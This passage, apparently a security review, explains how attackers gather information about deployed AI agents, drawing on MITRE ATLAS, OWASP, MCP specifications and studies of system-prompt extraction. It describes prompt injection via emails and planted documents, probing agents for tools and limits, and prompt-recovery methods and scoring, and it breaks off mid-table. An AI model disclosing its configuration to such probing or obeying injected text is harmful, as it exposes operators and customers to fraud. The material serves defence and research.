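# Reconnaissance against AI agents: what deployed agents reveal about their instructions, tools and limits

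## The parts of a deployed agent and who can see them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. For example, a shop's chatbot is an agent if it can issue refunds rather than only explain the returns policy. Companies use agents for customer support, programming and office work. Each agent has instructions, a list of tools, and limits on spending or access. Outsiders do not normally see this configuration, so someone who means to attack an agent may first try to learn it. Security specialists call this stage reconnaissance, a military term for gathering information about a target in order to plan a later attack.

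How much an agent can reveal depends a good deal on where each of its parts is located. The model can repeat parts that reach it as text, but other parts never reach it.

### The components

The model at the centre of an agent is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It usually runs on its developer's computers, and the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for its configuration, pays for access. The model's context is everything it takes in before producing a reply. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, comes before the user's messages, and users don't normally see it. Each tool has a definition that gives the model the tool's name, description and parameters (the values the model has to fill in, such as an order number). The operator's software may also add notes kept from earlier conversations, called memory,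 and passages from connected documents such as a product manual.

Ordinary software around the model carries the messages, runs the tools and holds the passwords. It also enforces the permissions, which determine what the agent may do regardless of the model's output. Many operators add filters, separate programs that inspect incoming user messages or outgoing replies. A user who gets a refusal often can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it.

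The tools often run on servers that belong to another company. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and tool. In November 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to replace those connectors with a single open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and tools (Model Context Protocol, *Specification*, 2025). Agents use it to discover and call tools on a server. Since December 2025 the protocol has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation.

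Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol meant to let agents from different vendors find one another and delegate tasks. Google announced it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. Each agent describes itself to others in a machine-readable file called an agent card.

### One refund, step by step

An invented online kitchenware shop can serve as an example. Its support agent has two tools, one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund of up to £100. Refunds are a common example in this field, and OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists them among the things a tool might do. The shop rents its model from a provider, and a separate company runs the order and payment system, which the agent reaches through MCP. The example assumes that encryption protects every connection.

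Before any customer writes, the shop's software requests a list of tools from the order company's server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires the server to return the tools available to that caller, and allows it to shorten the list to fit the caller's credentials. The shop and the order company can both read this exchange, but the customer can't. Someone watching the network between the two companies can tell when their machines are in contact and roughly how much data passes.

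A customer writes that the kettle from order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for the £38 back. The shop's software runs the message through an input filter, then adds the system prompt, the two tool definitions, a note from memory that the same customer returned a pan in spring, and the returns policy page on damaged goods. It sends all of this to the model. The customer sees only the message in the chat window. The shop can read everything, and so can the model provider, whose computers process it. The order company has received nothing yet. Someone watching the customer's side of the network sees encrypted traffic to the shop. They would have to watch the shop's side to see that a model provider is involved.

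The model's first output is a structured request that names the look-up tool and gives the order number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The shop's software reads the request and, if it accepts it, sends it to the order company.

That company can now see a call to the look-up tool, the order number and the shop's credentials, but it should not see the chat. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that servers get only the context they need, while the full conversation stays with the host, the application that runs the agent. This doesn't fully keep the conversation from servers, because the model fills in the parameters. If the refund tool has a free-text box for the reason, the model will probably put some of the customer's complaint in it.

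How much an observer on the network can see at this step depends on their position. MCP's revision of July 2026 moved some information about each call into headers, the labels that travel ahead of a web request's contents. The Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) notes that operators can route traffic by a header that names the method, so a machine that reads headers can tell a request for the tool list from a request to use a tool. Servers can also mark individual parameters for copying into headers. Under the protocol, developers should not do this with passwords, keys or personal data, since intermediaries can read them. Encryption still hides all of this from outsiders, but not from a proxy that decrypts the shop's traffic to route it, and a contractor may well run that proxy.

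The order record comes back, showing that a £38 order was paid for by card and delivered on Tuesday. The shop's software adds the record to the conversation and sends the whole conversation, including the model's own request, back to the model. Anthropic points out that the model receives the result but never the code that produced it. The order company knows what it sent but not what the model does with it. The network observer sees another burst of encrypted traffic, and the customer may see a line about checking the order. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that the shop also show users which tools the model has and when it is using one, and ask them to confirm before it acts. Following this advice would give attackers some of the information they look for, since every user would see it, but it would also give honest users a chance to stop a bad call.

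Finally, the model requests a refund of £38. The shop's software compares the amount with £100 and passes the request to the order company's server, which makes its own checks because MCP requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. The order company sees the refund call and its amount, while the shop sees the call and the outcome. The model then writes a reply saying the money is on its way, and an output filter inspects it before the customer reads it. Someone watching the network sees traffic much like that of the previous step.

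### Why the model can repeat its tools but not its permissions

The model chooses a tool by reading its definition, so the definition has to reach the model as text. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's API combines the tool definitions, the tool settings and any system prompt the operator wrote into a single system prompt. OpenAI similarly injects function definitions into the system message, where they take up room in the context and the operator pays for them as input.

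Both companies also tell developers to write these definitions at length. Anthropic asks for at least three or four sentences per tool, covering what it does, when not to use it and what it will not return. OpenAI suggests an "intern test" of whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model gets. A definition that passes would explain the function to an outsider just as well. Because a model can reproduce text from its context, it can recite its tool definitions about as easily as it can quote the customer's last message. Training or instructions may lead it to decline, but the definitions are still in its context.

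An exception is an agent with many tools, which may load some definitions only when a search turns them up. OpenAI recommends having fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn. The model cannot quote a definition that has not been loaded, so its account of its tools may be honest but incomplete.

OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a community that publishes security guidance for developers, has made a similar shift in its widely used list of risks for language-model applications. The 2025 list had an entry on system prompt leakage. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 list instead has one on "hidden context exposure". The new entry covers tool schemas and policies as well as the prompt, which makes sense because they all sit in one context.

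Permissions can be enforced outside the model's context. In the shop, a program that the model never receives checks refunds against the £100 limit, so the model can't recite the limit from that code. But error messages can reveal it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) separates errors in the form of a request from errors in carrying it out, and recommends passing the second kind to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. Its example is a rejected travel booking, with an error message that explains that the date must be in the future and gives today's date. If the shop's server rejects a £140 refund with a message that includes the limit, the limit enters the context and the model can repeat it, though the program still enforces it.

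Telling the model the limit is not enough, mainly because of prompt injection, which is text that causes a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The attacker may type this text to the agent directly or plant it in something the agent will read later, such as an email or a web page.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no inherent division between the two, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection,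 and wants the effort to go into fixed, non-AI safeguards on what the system can do. Operators should assume that an attacker who controls the model's output has, in effect, direct access to the tools. David C also passes on a rule of thumb that while a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent would therefore not have access to the refund tool while reading emails from strangers.

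OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* reaches a similar position in discussing secrecy. It says that operators should treat the system prompt as neither a secret nor a security control, and that authorisation checks belong in deterministic, auditable software. Its example is a bank whose chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 in its system prompt. Leaking the limit helps an attacker, but the underlying fault is that the bank relied on the prompt to enforce it.

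Software can make some decisions in place of the model, as well as check the ones the model makes. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in what the program already knows. In its refund example, the customer has already picked an order from a menu, so the code should supply the order number and the refund tool should have no parameter for it. In the kitchenware shop, nothing typed in the chat could then direct the refund to a different customer's order.

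### Stated, instructed and enforced capability

An agent's stated capabilities are the ones described in the model's replies, its instructed capabilities are the ones described in the model's context, and its enforced capabilities are the ones the surrounding code and credentials allow. The three are easy to confuse, and they roughly agree in a well-kept deployment, but nothing guarantees that they match.

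Suppose the kitchenware agent tells a customer that it can change a delivery address, but it has no tool for doing so. The model has produced a plausible sentence about what support agents do, and an attacker who plans around it will waste time. Or suppose the system prompt includes an instruction not to bring up refunds, and when a customer asks, the agent denies that it can issue them. In this case the agent can do more than it states, and anyone auditing it by asking it questions would be wrongly reassured.

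An agent's instructions can also differ from what the software enforces. If the shop cuts the ceiling to £50 in its software and forgets to update the prompt, the model will keep offering £80 refunds that then fail, which is embarrassing but mostly harmless. The problem is more serious when the prompt states a £100 limit, but the credential that the shop's software presents to the payment server is good for any amount and no program checks the amount. The agent will behave well in ordinary use, because models mostly follow their instructions, and the shop may believe for months that it has an enforced limit. But the limit exists only in the prompt, so one successful prompt injection is enough to get past it.

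This excess of real power over intended power is a large part of what OWASP calls excessive agency. In OWASP's announcement of its 2026 list (OWASP, 2026), a contributor from the security company Zenity ranks excessive agency third and describes it as the risk on which expert judgment and the record of real incidents agree most clearly. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, argues there that defenders have to assume models will sometimes fail or be fooled, and calls for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". The announcement also introduces an Agent Control Standard, which OWASP presents as a step towards enforcement while an agent is running. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, and the people who build on it should do so.

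An outsider who questions an agent learns its stated capability, and sometimes its instructed capability if the model quotes its context accurately. Neither shows whether anything outside the prompt enforces the £100 limit. The shop can find out by reading its own code and checking what the agent's credentials permit.

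## What counts as reconnaissance

Reconnaissance serves a later attack, so whether an act counts depends on why someone does it. A customer who asks the kitchenware shop's agent whether it can issue refunds probably wants a refund. A fraudster may send the same question to find out whether the agent is worth attacking. The shop can't tell the purpose from the question alone.

Some definitions avoid this problem by leaving purpose out. *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It*, by the security company Zenity's research arm, Zenity Labs, defines reconnaissance as the systematic discovery and mapping of publicly deployed agents, including their tools, data sources and login requirements. An observer can check whether someone is doing that. But the definition also covers a regulator taking a census of public chatbots, and it may miss a fraudster who asks one well-chosen question. *ATLAS*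 (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, instead describes an adversary who gathers information to plan future operations. That wording includes purpose and seems the better choice, provided that people treat conduct as evidence of purpose and not as proof.

There is often little evidence of the intent behind a request. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out that the content of a command to delete user data isn't enough to show whether it is an administrator's routine request or a prompt injection. They argue that the context of authorisation can show this. That works for deletion, because the administrator has permission and the attacker doesn't. It helps less with questions, because a shop that puts an agent on its public website has given everyone,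 including fraudsters, permission to ask it things.

Purpose can also change. A customer might ask about a shop's refund limit in March and think of abusing it only in June. Strictly speaking, the March question was not reconnaissance, though the shop disclosed the same information as if it had been.

### Active probing and passive observation

Probing means sending an agent or its servers requests meant to reveal how they are built or what their limits are. Passive observation means learning about an agent from traffic or public traces without sending it anything. MITRE similarly separates active scanning from reconnaissance techniques that involve no direct contact with the victim's system. Its entry on active scanning includes looking for public chat agents and emailing an organisation's service address to see whether an AI replies. An attacker who makes no contact can still read the organisation's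 research papers, engineering blogs and website.

Developers sometimes leave an agent's configuration files where anyone can read them. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration*, an April 2026 entry, covers attackers who collect such files, which may contain the system prompt, the list of tools and even credentials. Reading a file sends nothing to the agent, so it leaves no trace in the chat log. The operator may still notice, since MITRE says victims can learn something about who has fetched public AI material hosted on their own infrastructure.

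Attackers can also passively observe groups of agents. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), cooperating agents coordinate by putting their plans in shared logs and broadcasting information, whereas a single agent keeps its planning internal. An eavesdropper could use this information to profile the whole team's capabilities and weaknesses. The eavesdropper would usually need access to the logs or the internal network first, so passive observation can follow a break-in as well as precede one.

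### The ATLAS entry on agent configuration

The closest technique in MITRE's ATLAS is *Discover AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0084), in which adversaries try to learn how the agents on a victim's system are set up, including which tools and services the agents can use. Adversaries may open the operator's management dashboard, read the agent's configuration files, or ask the agent. A shop's customers can normally only ask the agent.

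MITRE introduced the technique in September 2025 with three sub-techniques:

- *Embedded Knowledge* concerns the data sources an agent can reach, which may include customer data, internal policies or credentials. Knowing them helps an adversary understand the agent's role and pick out valuable targets.
- *Tool Definitions* concerns the actions an agent can carry out. A tool that sends email, for example, also gives an attacker a possible way to get data out.
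- *Activation Triggers* concerns whatever sets an agent to work, such as an incoming email or a newly added document. An outsider who knows the trigger may be able to start the agent without ever logging in.

For the kitchenware agent, these would be the returns policy, the look-up and refund tools, and a message in the chat window. In March 2026 MITRE added a fourth sub-technique, call chains, which are paths through an agent's software from a user's input or the model's output to a function that runs code. An attacker would look for them in the software and its configuration.

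None of the four specifically covers what an agent refuses to do or where its permissions end, although someone planning to abuse refunds would want to know about the £100 limit. A separate technique covers the system prompt.

MITRE rates the technique and all its sub-techniques "Demonstrated", the middle of three labels. The highest, "Realized", is for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, and active scanning already has that label. Zenity worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS. It sells protection for agents, which gives it a commercial interest in the threat but also the practical experience needed to describe it.

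### Before access and after it

ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim in using them. It lists sixteen tactics, with Reconnaissance first, Initial Access third and Discovery tenth. MITRE describes Discovery as learning about a system and its internal network, and calls this a "post-compromise" objective. It places the technique Discover AI Agent Configuration only under Discovery.

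On an ordinary company network this division is fairly clear. Anyone can read the company's website, but listing the files on its internal servers takes a stolen password or some other way in. But a public agent accepts questions from anyone and answers them from a context that includes its tool definitions. Under the ATLAS scheme, finding the shop's chat window is Reconnaissance and then asking about the agent's tools is Discovery, even though nobody has broken into anything.

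MITRE's case studies include Discovery on both sides of the line. In one, researchers looked for support addresses on an organisation's website and emailed them to see whether an AI agent was answering, which MITRE counts as Reconnaissance. It counts another email, which carried a malicious prompt, as Initial Access. From the agent's reply, the researchers inferred that incoming email activated the agent and that it had a tool for sending email. MITRE classes both inferences as Discovery. The researchers gained access by writing to an inbox meant for messages from strangers.

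The order is different in a case about Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in response to events on the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers first studied the product's code and worked out which tools it had and which events triggered it. They then delivered a malicious prompt in a laboratory set-up. MITRE records two Discovery steps before Initial Access in this case.

Practitioners have trouble with the classification too. OpenClaw is an open-source agent whose developers publish a threat model based on ATLAS. They list asking an agent about its tools under *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, but give it the number of a different ATLAS technique, one for access to a model through its programming interface.

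ATLAS is still useful, since its tactics describe aims and real attackers don't have to follow them in order. But someone sorting incident reports by ATLAS number shouldn't treat a Discovery label as evidence of a breach. With a public agent, it is more useful to ask whether the information serves a later attack than whether the person asking has already gained access.

### What the knowledge is for

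*Know Your Agent* (Eliav, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) also argues that reconnaissance should continue throughout an attack, not just happen at the start. In penetration testing, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They gather information at every step and use it to strengthen the next one, and the paper argues that AI agents should be tested the same way.

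They model reconnaissance as a process and identify the "knowledge assets", or pieces of information, that an attacker tries to extract from an agent. They describe what these assets are, how attackers use them, and which of the agent's weaknesses attackers exploit. The attack they consider is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads.

Agents give out a great deal that no attacker needs, so it helps to link each piece of information to a use and a weakness. In the kitchenware shop, it would be useful for an attacker to know that the agent has a refund tool, because planted text has to request something the agent can do. The weakness is the mixing of commands and data that David C described. Knowing about the tool would be much less useful if software outside the model checked every refund against the order and the customer.

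Eliav and colleagues also built a framework, KYA, that automates this kind of testing from the outside, without access to the agent's internals. It probes an agent, builds a profile of it and uses the profile to craft attacks. They evaluated it on agent-security benchmarks and on a real coding agent, and released it together with its benchmarks. (The phrase "Know Your Agent" has a second, unrelated meaning. Tome (2026), in *Why We Need 'Know Your Agent' Standards Now*, uses it for proposed standards that would give agents verifiable identities.)

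An earlier paper, *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025), divides what attackers can know about an agent into its outputs and its design. The outputs include log files, actions and generated text, while the design includes the underlying model, the tools and how the agent manages memory. Attackers who know the design can tailor an attack to it, for example to a web agent that reads images of pages as well as their code. Outputs can help attackers work out the design and see how well an attack is going. An attacker who has planted a document in a database, and can see how often users retrieve it, can revise it so that they retrieve it more. This attacker is still learning about the target after the attack has begun, as Eliav and colleagues would expect.

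### Activities that resemble reconnaissance

An attacker may use prompt injection to make a model describe itself. In the support-inbox case, an injected instruction produced the reply that revealed the email tool. But reconnaissance often doesn't need injection. An agent may answer a plain question, and an attacker can read a public configuration file without involving the model. An attacker can also send the same injection to thousands of agents without first learning anything about them.

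Finding an agent's behavioural boundary is reconnaissance. Jailbreaking means getting past that boundary, so that the model does something it was trained or instructed to refuse. A failed jailbreak can still serve as reconnaissance, because the attacker learns something from the refusal about where the boundary is.

An attacker learns that a tool exists before stealing the data behind it. The researchers in the support-inbox case first learned that the agent could read a file of customer-support account owners and retrieve customer records, which MITRE classes as Discovery. They then had the agent retrieve the entire file and all the records, which MITRE classes as Collection. The distinction is less clear when the configuration is itself confidential. If an agent's instructions contain a password, anyone who reads them to plan an attack has already stolen the password.

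Copying a model also involves asking it many questions. MITRE describes adversaries who repeatedly query a private model and use its outputs to train another that behaves like it. The copy reproduces the model's behaviour but not the operator's permissions. Copying a model for purely commercial reasons is not reconnaissance. But if an attacker uses the copy to develop attacks offline, out of the operator's sight, making it is part of preparing the attack.

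Authorised testing can look exactly like hostile reconnaissance, because a good tester does what an attacker would do. *AGENTSEC09-BP02 Conduct context-aware penetration testing with multi-agent attack simulation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends tests in which attacking agents adapt to whatever the application reveals and build a detailed understanding of its architecture and data flows. This is reconnaissance, but the owner's permission makes it legitimate, and the tester should be able to show that permission when the security team notices the traffic.

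### Hard cases

**A customer asks what the agent can do.** The customer wants help, so this isn't reconnaissance, and most shops would want the agent to answer. Yet OpenClaw's threat model lists the same question as a threat, with no specific safeguard against it, and rates the remaining risk as low. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, asked public assistants simple questions about themselves and their surroundings, and considers the answers useful for a more tailored attack.

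Authorisation can't settle whether a question is reconnaissance, because everyone is allowed to ask. Volume and persistence help a little. Forty rewordings of a question the agent has declined to answer look suspicious, but customers who can't get a refund also repeat themselves. How the asker later uses the answer would settle it, but the shop usually finds out too late. For a single question, the shop doesn't really need to know, because the agent shouldn't give anonymous customers any answer that would be dangerous for a fraudster to have.

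**A competitor asks the same thing.** A rival shop that wants to match the refund service is doing market research. It may ask far more questions than a fraudster would, and keep at it for weeks, so volume and persistence are misleading signs of an attack here. If the shop's terms of use forbid this, the rival is breaking a contract, but that doesn't turn its research into planning an attack. Only the later use of the answers distinguishes market research from reconnaissance. The questions were market research if the rival launches a similar service, and reconnaissance if it uses the answers to disrupt the shop's agent.

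**A researcher tests without permission.** This counts as reconnaissance if the researcher gathers information in order to attack the agent and show that the attack works. Intending to publish the result or warn the operator affects how much blame the researcher deserves, but it doesn't make the test authorised. The Claude Code Action researchers largely avoided this problem by working in a laboratory set-up.

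MITRE also describes a researcher who found hundreds of control panels for ClawdBot, a personal AI agent, exposed on the public internet. The researcher got into panels that had login protection and read credentials and a system prompt. MITRE doesn't mention any permission from the owners. Getting into those panels and reading their contents went well beyond reconnaissance, whatever the motive. Operators have trouble establishing motive even with good records. Zenity Labs could only estimate that one set of probes against AI systems came from attackers and not researchers.

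**A crawler fetches an agent card.** Operators publish agent cards so that other agents can find them, so a crawler that fetches a public card has permission in any ordinary sense. Fetching many cards is weak evidence of reconnaissance, since a search index also needs to collect as many as possible. The same collection could serve as a list of targets, as Zenity Labs describes for public registries of MCP servers. Whether the fetch counts as reconnaissance depends on how the card is used later, which the operator may never see. If the crawler takes the card from a third party's copy, the operator doesn't see the request either. MITRE advises against publicly documenting sensitive tool definitions and capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with publishing a file meant to announce an agent's skills.

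**Another agent compares providers.** Someone who wants a kettle asks a shopping agent to find the shop with the best returns policy, and it sends the same list of questions to twenty shops' agents in under a minute. Because the questions are systematic and automated, they look more like a scan in the logs than the fraudster's single question does, but their purpose is to help the shopper choose where to buy. The identity standards that Tome discusses could help a shop identify the agent and perhaps who is responsible for it, which would be useful if trouble followed. They wouldn't show what the person behind the agent intends to do with the answers. If the agent returns with an order, the shop can be fairly confident that it was comparing providers, but even if it doesn't, the most likely explanation is that another shop had a better offer.

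## System prompt leakage and what it is worth to an attacker

An agent's system prompt contains much of what an attacker would like to know about the agent. The kitchenware shop's prompt might contain the returns policy, when the model should offer a refund, and the £100 limit. The prompt leaks when an outsider recovers its content from the agent's replies. Researchers have shown since 2022 that this is often easy. They have done much less work on how far a recovered prompt helps with a later attack, and the most direct measurement so far, from November 2026, has serious problems.

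### What counts as a leak

A leak can be verbatim, near-verbatim or equivalent in meaning. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) defines the first two in ways a program can check. Its exact match requires every sentence of the real prompt to appear verbatim in the attacker's reconstruction. One changed capital letter fails this test, so the paper also uses an approximate match. This takes the longest sequence of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes) that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and requires it to cover at least 90% of the prompt.

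Equivalence in meaning is harder to measure. Suppose the shop's prompt tells the model to refund damaged items up to £100 without asking for a photo. A reconstruction that reads "breakages under a hundred pounds get their money back, no picture needed" would fail both tests, but it would still give a fraudster all the useful details. Researchers try to catch such cases with embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, where 1 means they point the same way. But a reconstruction that only describes a friendly assistant who helps customers with refunds would probably score fairly high too, because it is on the same subject. Whether a study counts that as a leak depends on the threshold the researchers set.

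### Early results

The first demonstrations used models that are now long out of date. In 2022 Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro got a model to print its hidden prompt with what *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) calls an extremely simple request. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues systematically tested 11 models, using prompts whose text they already knew. By an approximate measure, they recovered more than half of the prompts from every model and 86% from GPT-4. By an exact measure, they recovered 63% from GPT-4. None of these models had an instruction to keep its prompt secret.

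Commercial services were harder to judge, because outsiders rarely have the real prompt to compare with. Claude 3 was an exception, since a version of its prompt was public. The reconstruction lacked three sentences of the public version and contained one extra sentence. Several attempts had produced the same text, so Zhang and colleagues thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime. They may well have been right, but they could not confirm it, and later studies have had the same problem on a larger scale.

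### What leaked prompts contain

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report the largest survey of deployed applications in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. They tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked their system prompts, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% by platform.

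When possible, the researchers asked the developer to confirm that the recovered text was the system prompt. Otherwise, they repeated the query ten times, required consistent content in at least seven replies, and had two people review the logs separately. Agreement between replies is weaker evidence than a developer's confirmation, because a model can also fabricate similar content across replies.

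Every leaked prompt revealed how its application worked, in enough detail for someone to copy it. Far fewer leaks exposed more sensitive content. About 5.1% exposed workflow information, such as how the application calls its tools and with what parameters. Another 4.7% exposed private documents from a connected knowledge base, and 2.9% exposed developers' personal details, in some cases a home address. Access secrets such as keys and private service addresses appeared in 1.6%, or about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had pasted the key for a mapping service into the prompt, so anyone who recovered the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

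A leak can therefore be very useful to an attacker or almost useless, depending on what the developer put in the prompt. All six platforms acknowledged the reports, but only Alibaba and Baidu formally rated the problem, both as medium severity.

### Two results from 2026

Two papers seem to disagree about how exposed system prompts now are. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported "full or near-complete system prompt recovery" from 41 commercial models. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) found that existing methods recover less as prompts grow longer and as operators filter what users can see.

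| | Zheng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 41 models: 12 closed, 23 with downloadable weights, 6 modified by third parties | GPT-4o with 150 different prompts, and six agents that operate screens |
| Real prompt known? | For a few targets | For all |
| Measure of success | Separate attempts agree with each other | The recovered text resembles the real prompt |
| Main result | All 41 counted as successes | Recovery declines from short prompts of about 100 tokens to commercial ones of over 4,000 |

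Some of the apparent conflict arises because the two claims cover different methods. In the January paper, Zheng and colleagues claim success for their own new automated method. The decline that Li and colleagues report in the November paper concerns older methods, and they did not test the new one. They measured the decline with a single older method, though they later compared five. Where the two papers overlap, they largely agree. Zheng and colleagues also ran three older methods against a known prompt of 1,168 tokens, and all three did worse on GPT-4o than on DeepSeek V3, by 22% to 41%.

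Zheng and colleagues counted a system prompt as recovered if separate attempts on the same model produced texts with an average similarity of at least 0.7. All 41 models met that threshold, but only 73.2% would have met a threshold of 0.8, and 46.3% a threshold of 0.85. The researchers also sorted the recovered texts by quality. Only one, from xAI's Grok, was verbatim, while 29% contained detailed rules and priorities and 68% amounted to a basic identity and generic guidelines. At most 13 of the 41 could therefore be described as "full or near-complete".

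The missing ground truth is a bigger problem, because agreement between attempts doesn't show where the text came from. Companies train most commercial models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and such a model will describe itself that way with or without a system prompt. The paper's worked example of a success has this weakness. Its two replies score 0.891 for similarity, and both say that the assistant is helpful, safe and truthful and declines harmful requests. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Developers who use it normally write the system prompt themselves, so it is unclear how many of the 41 had a hidden prompt to recover.

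The models' mistakes about their own origins also suggest that at least part of the recovered text came from training rather than from a prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, attributed itself to StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on how the researchers asked, but the extraction still counted as a success, with an average agreement of 0.770. Zheng and colleagues attribute such errors to training on other companies' outputs.

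However, the method did well against several products whose prompts the researchers could check. Its version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 against the one xAI publishes. Its version of part of the prompt for Anthropic's Claude Code scored 0.94 against text that others had taken from the software package. For two open-source coding agents, the scores were 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. These scores are good evidence that deployed agents leak real instructions, but they cover only a few products.

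The paper also reports a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and similarity to the real prompt in its controlled tests, which would make agreement a good substitute for ground truth. However, at least one set of these tests used prompts built from the models' earlier descriptions of themselves, so a model that simply gave its usual self-description would look accurate.

The missing ground truth and the low threshold probably explain most of the apparent disagreement between the two papers. The targets also matter, because a bare model reached through a developer's interface shows everything it writes, whereas a deployed agent may show the user only a final answer or a click on a screen. For an operator with a long prompt and filtered output, the November results are more relevant.

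### Fidelity, functionality and adversarial utility

Li and colleagues assess a recovered prompt with three measures:

- *Fidelity* is how closely the recovered text resembles the real prompt.
- *Functionality* is how closely a model behaves like the original when it runs on the recovered prompt. The researchers put the same ordinary questions to both versions and compare the replies. For agents they also compare the actions.
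- *Adversarial utility* is the success rate of a later attack that uses the recovered prompt, minus the success rate of an attack without it. If planted text hijacks an agent in 20% of trials without the prompt and 50% with it, the prompt's adversarial utility is 30 percentage points.

A reconstructed prompt can score high on one measure and low on another. A competitor who wants to copy the kitchenware shop's agent needs functionality and may not care about the original wording. A fraudster might need only one line about photos, so a reconstruction with poor fidelity could still have high adversarial utility.

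Fidelity can also be a misleading measure. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and generate a summary of scheduled events. They compare two possible reconstructions. One reverses the instruction's meaning and has the agent refuse to do each of these things. The other is faithful, although it puts the task into labelled fields, with "calendar" as the source and an operation that retrieves future appointments and produces a short overview of the user's schedule.

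BLEU, a measure of word overlap that researchers first developed for machine translation, gives the refusing version 59.11 out of 100 and the faithful one 2.54. The reason is visible in the arithmetic. BLEU counts how many runs of one, two, three and four tokens in the reconstruction also appear in the original. If each word and punctuation mark counts as a token, the refusing version has 31 tokens, of which 24 match. It also matches on 20 of its 30 pairs, 16 of its 29 triples and 12 of its 28 runs of four. BLEU multiplies these four fractions together and takes the fourth root:

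(24/31 × 20/30 × 16/29 × 12/28)^¼ ≈ 0.5911

The added refusals break up a few runs of words, but everything between them is copied word for word. The faithful version shares hardly any runs with the original because it uses different words.

An attacker who trusted the refusing version would conclude that the agent avoids calendars. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by meaning, also wrongly scores the refusing version higher, at 96.72 against 86.53 for the faithful one, so comparing meanings instead of exact words is not enough to solve the problem.

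Li and colleagues prefer to compare embeddings of whole texts, and they add their own measure, structural keyword matching. A language model lists the important terms in the real prompt, such as the system's role, its tool names, their parameters and any explicit constraints. The score is the percentage of those terms that appear in the reconstruction. This measures recovery of the parts of a prompt that an attacker could use, but it too can miss errors. If the reconstruction changes an instruction to open the calendar into an instruction not to open it, for example, it can still keep all of the instruction's keywords.

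Recent recoveries look much less complete when scored by keywords. On the chatbot, the five older methods recovered between 0.34% and 19.96% of the keywords on average, and the paper's new method recovered 30.89%. On the six screen-operating agents, the older methods recovered no keywords in 24 of the 30 combinations of method and agent, while the new method recovered between 4% and 76.92%.

Similarity in meaning stayed much higher throughout. One older method scored 74.38 for similarity against a phone agent's prompt without recovering a single keyword, which shows that a text can resemble the prompt and contain none of its specifics. Zheng and colleagues used a different embedding model, so their threshold of 0.7 isn't directly comparable with that score.

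The functionality results for agents showed the same pattern. Agents given prompts from the older methods produced text fairly similar to the original agent's but mostly failed to choose the same actions. Li and colleagues attribute the similar text to the underlying model, which can discuss the task sensibly without the original instructions. A test that compares only replies may therefore mislead an operator checking for leaks.

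### Does a recovered prompt help a later attack?

A leaked system prompt might help an attacker plan further attacks. Zheng and colleagues call prompt recovery the reconnaissance stage of a longer attack, because an attacker can learn from the text which requests an agent refuses, what exceptions it makes and how its tools are set up. They didn't test this by carrying out later attacks. Yang and colleagues cite two disclosed vulnerabilities, one in the coding agent Windsurf and one in an email assistant, in which prompt leakage could lead to the exposure of other data. In the Windsurf case, the leaked instructions would have helped an attacker misuse a tool that could reach sensitive configuration files. The leak would have mattered far less if the tool had been adequately protected.

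Such cases show that a leak can contribute to an attack, but not how much it adds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity scores don't measure how useful a leaked prompt is to an attacker. Li and colleagues tried to measure this directly by attempting a prompt injection on the chatbot, first without a recovered prompt and then with the prompts that each of six methods had recovered. The table below orders the methods by the share of keywords they recovered.

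| Keywords recovered, on average | Later injection succeeded |
|---|---|
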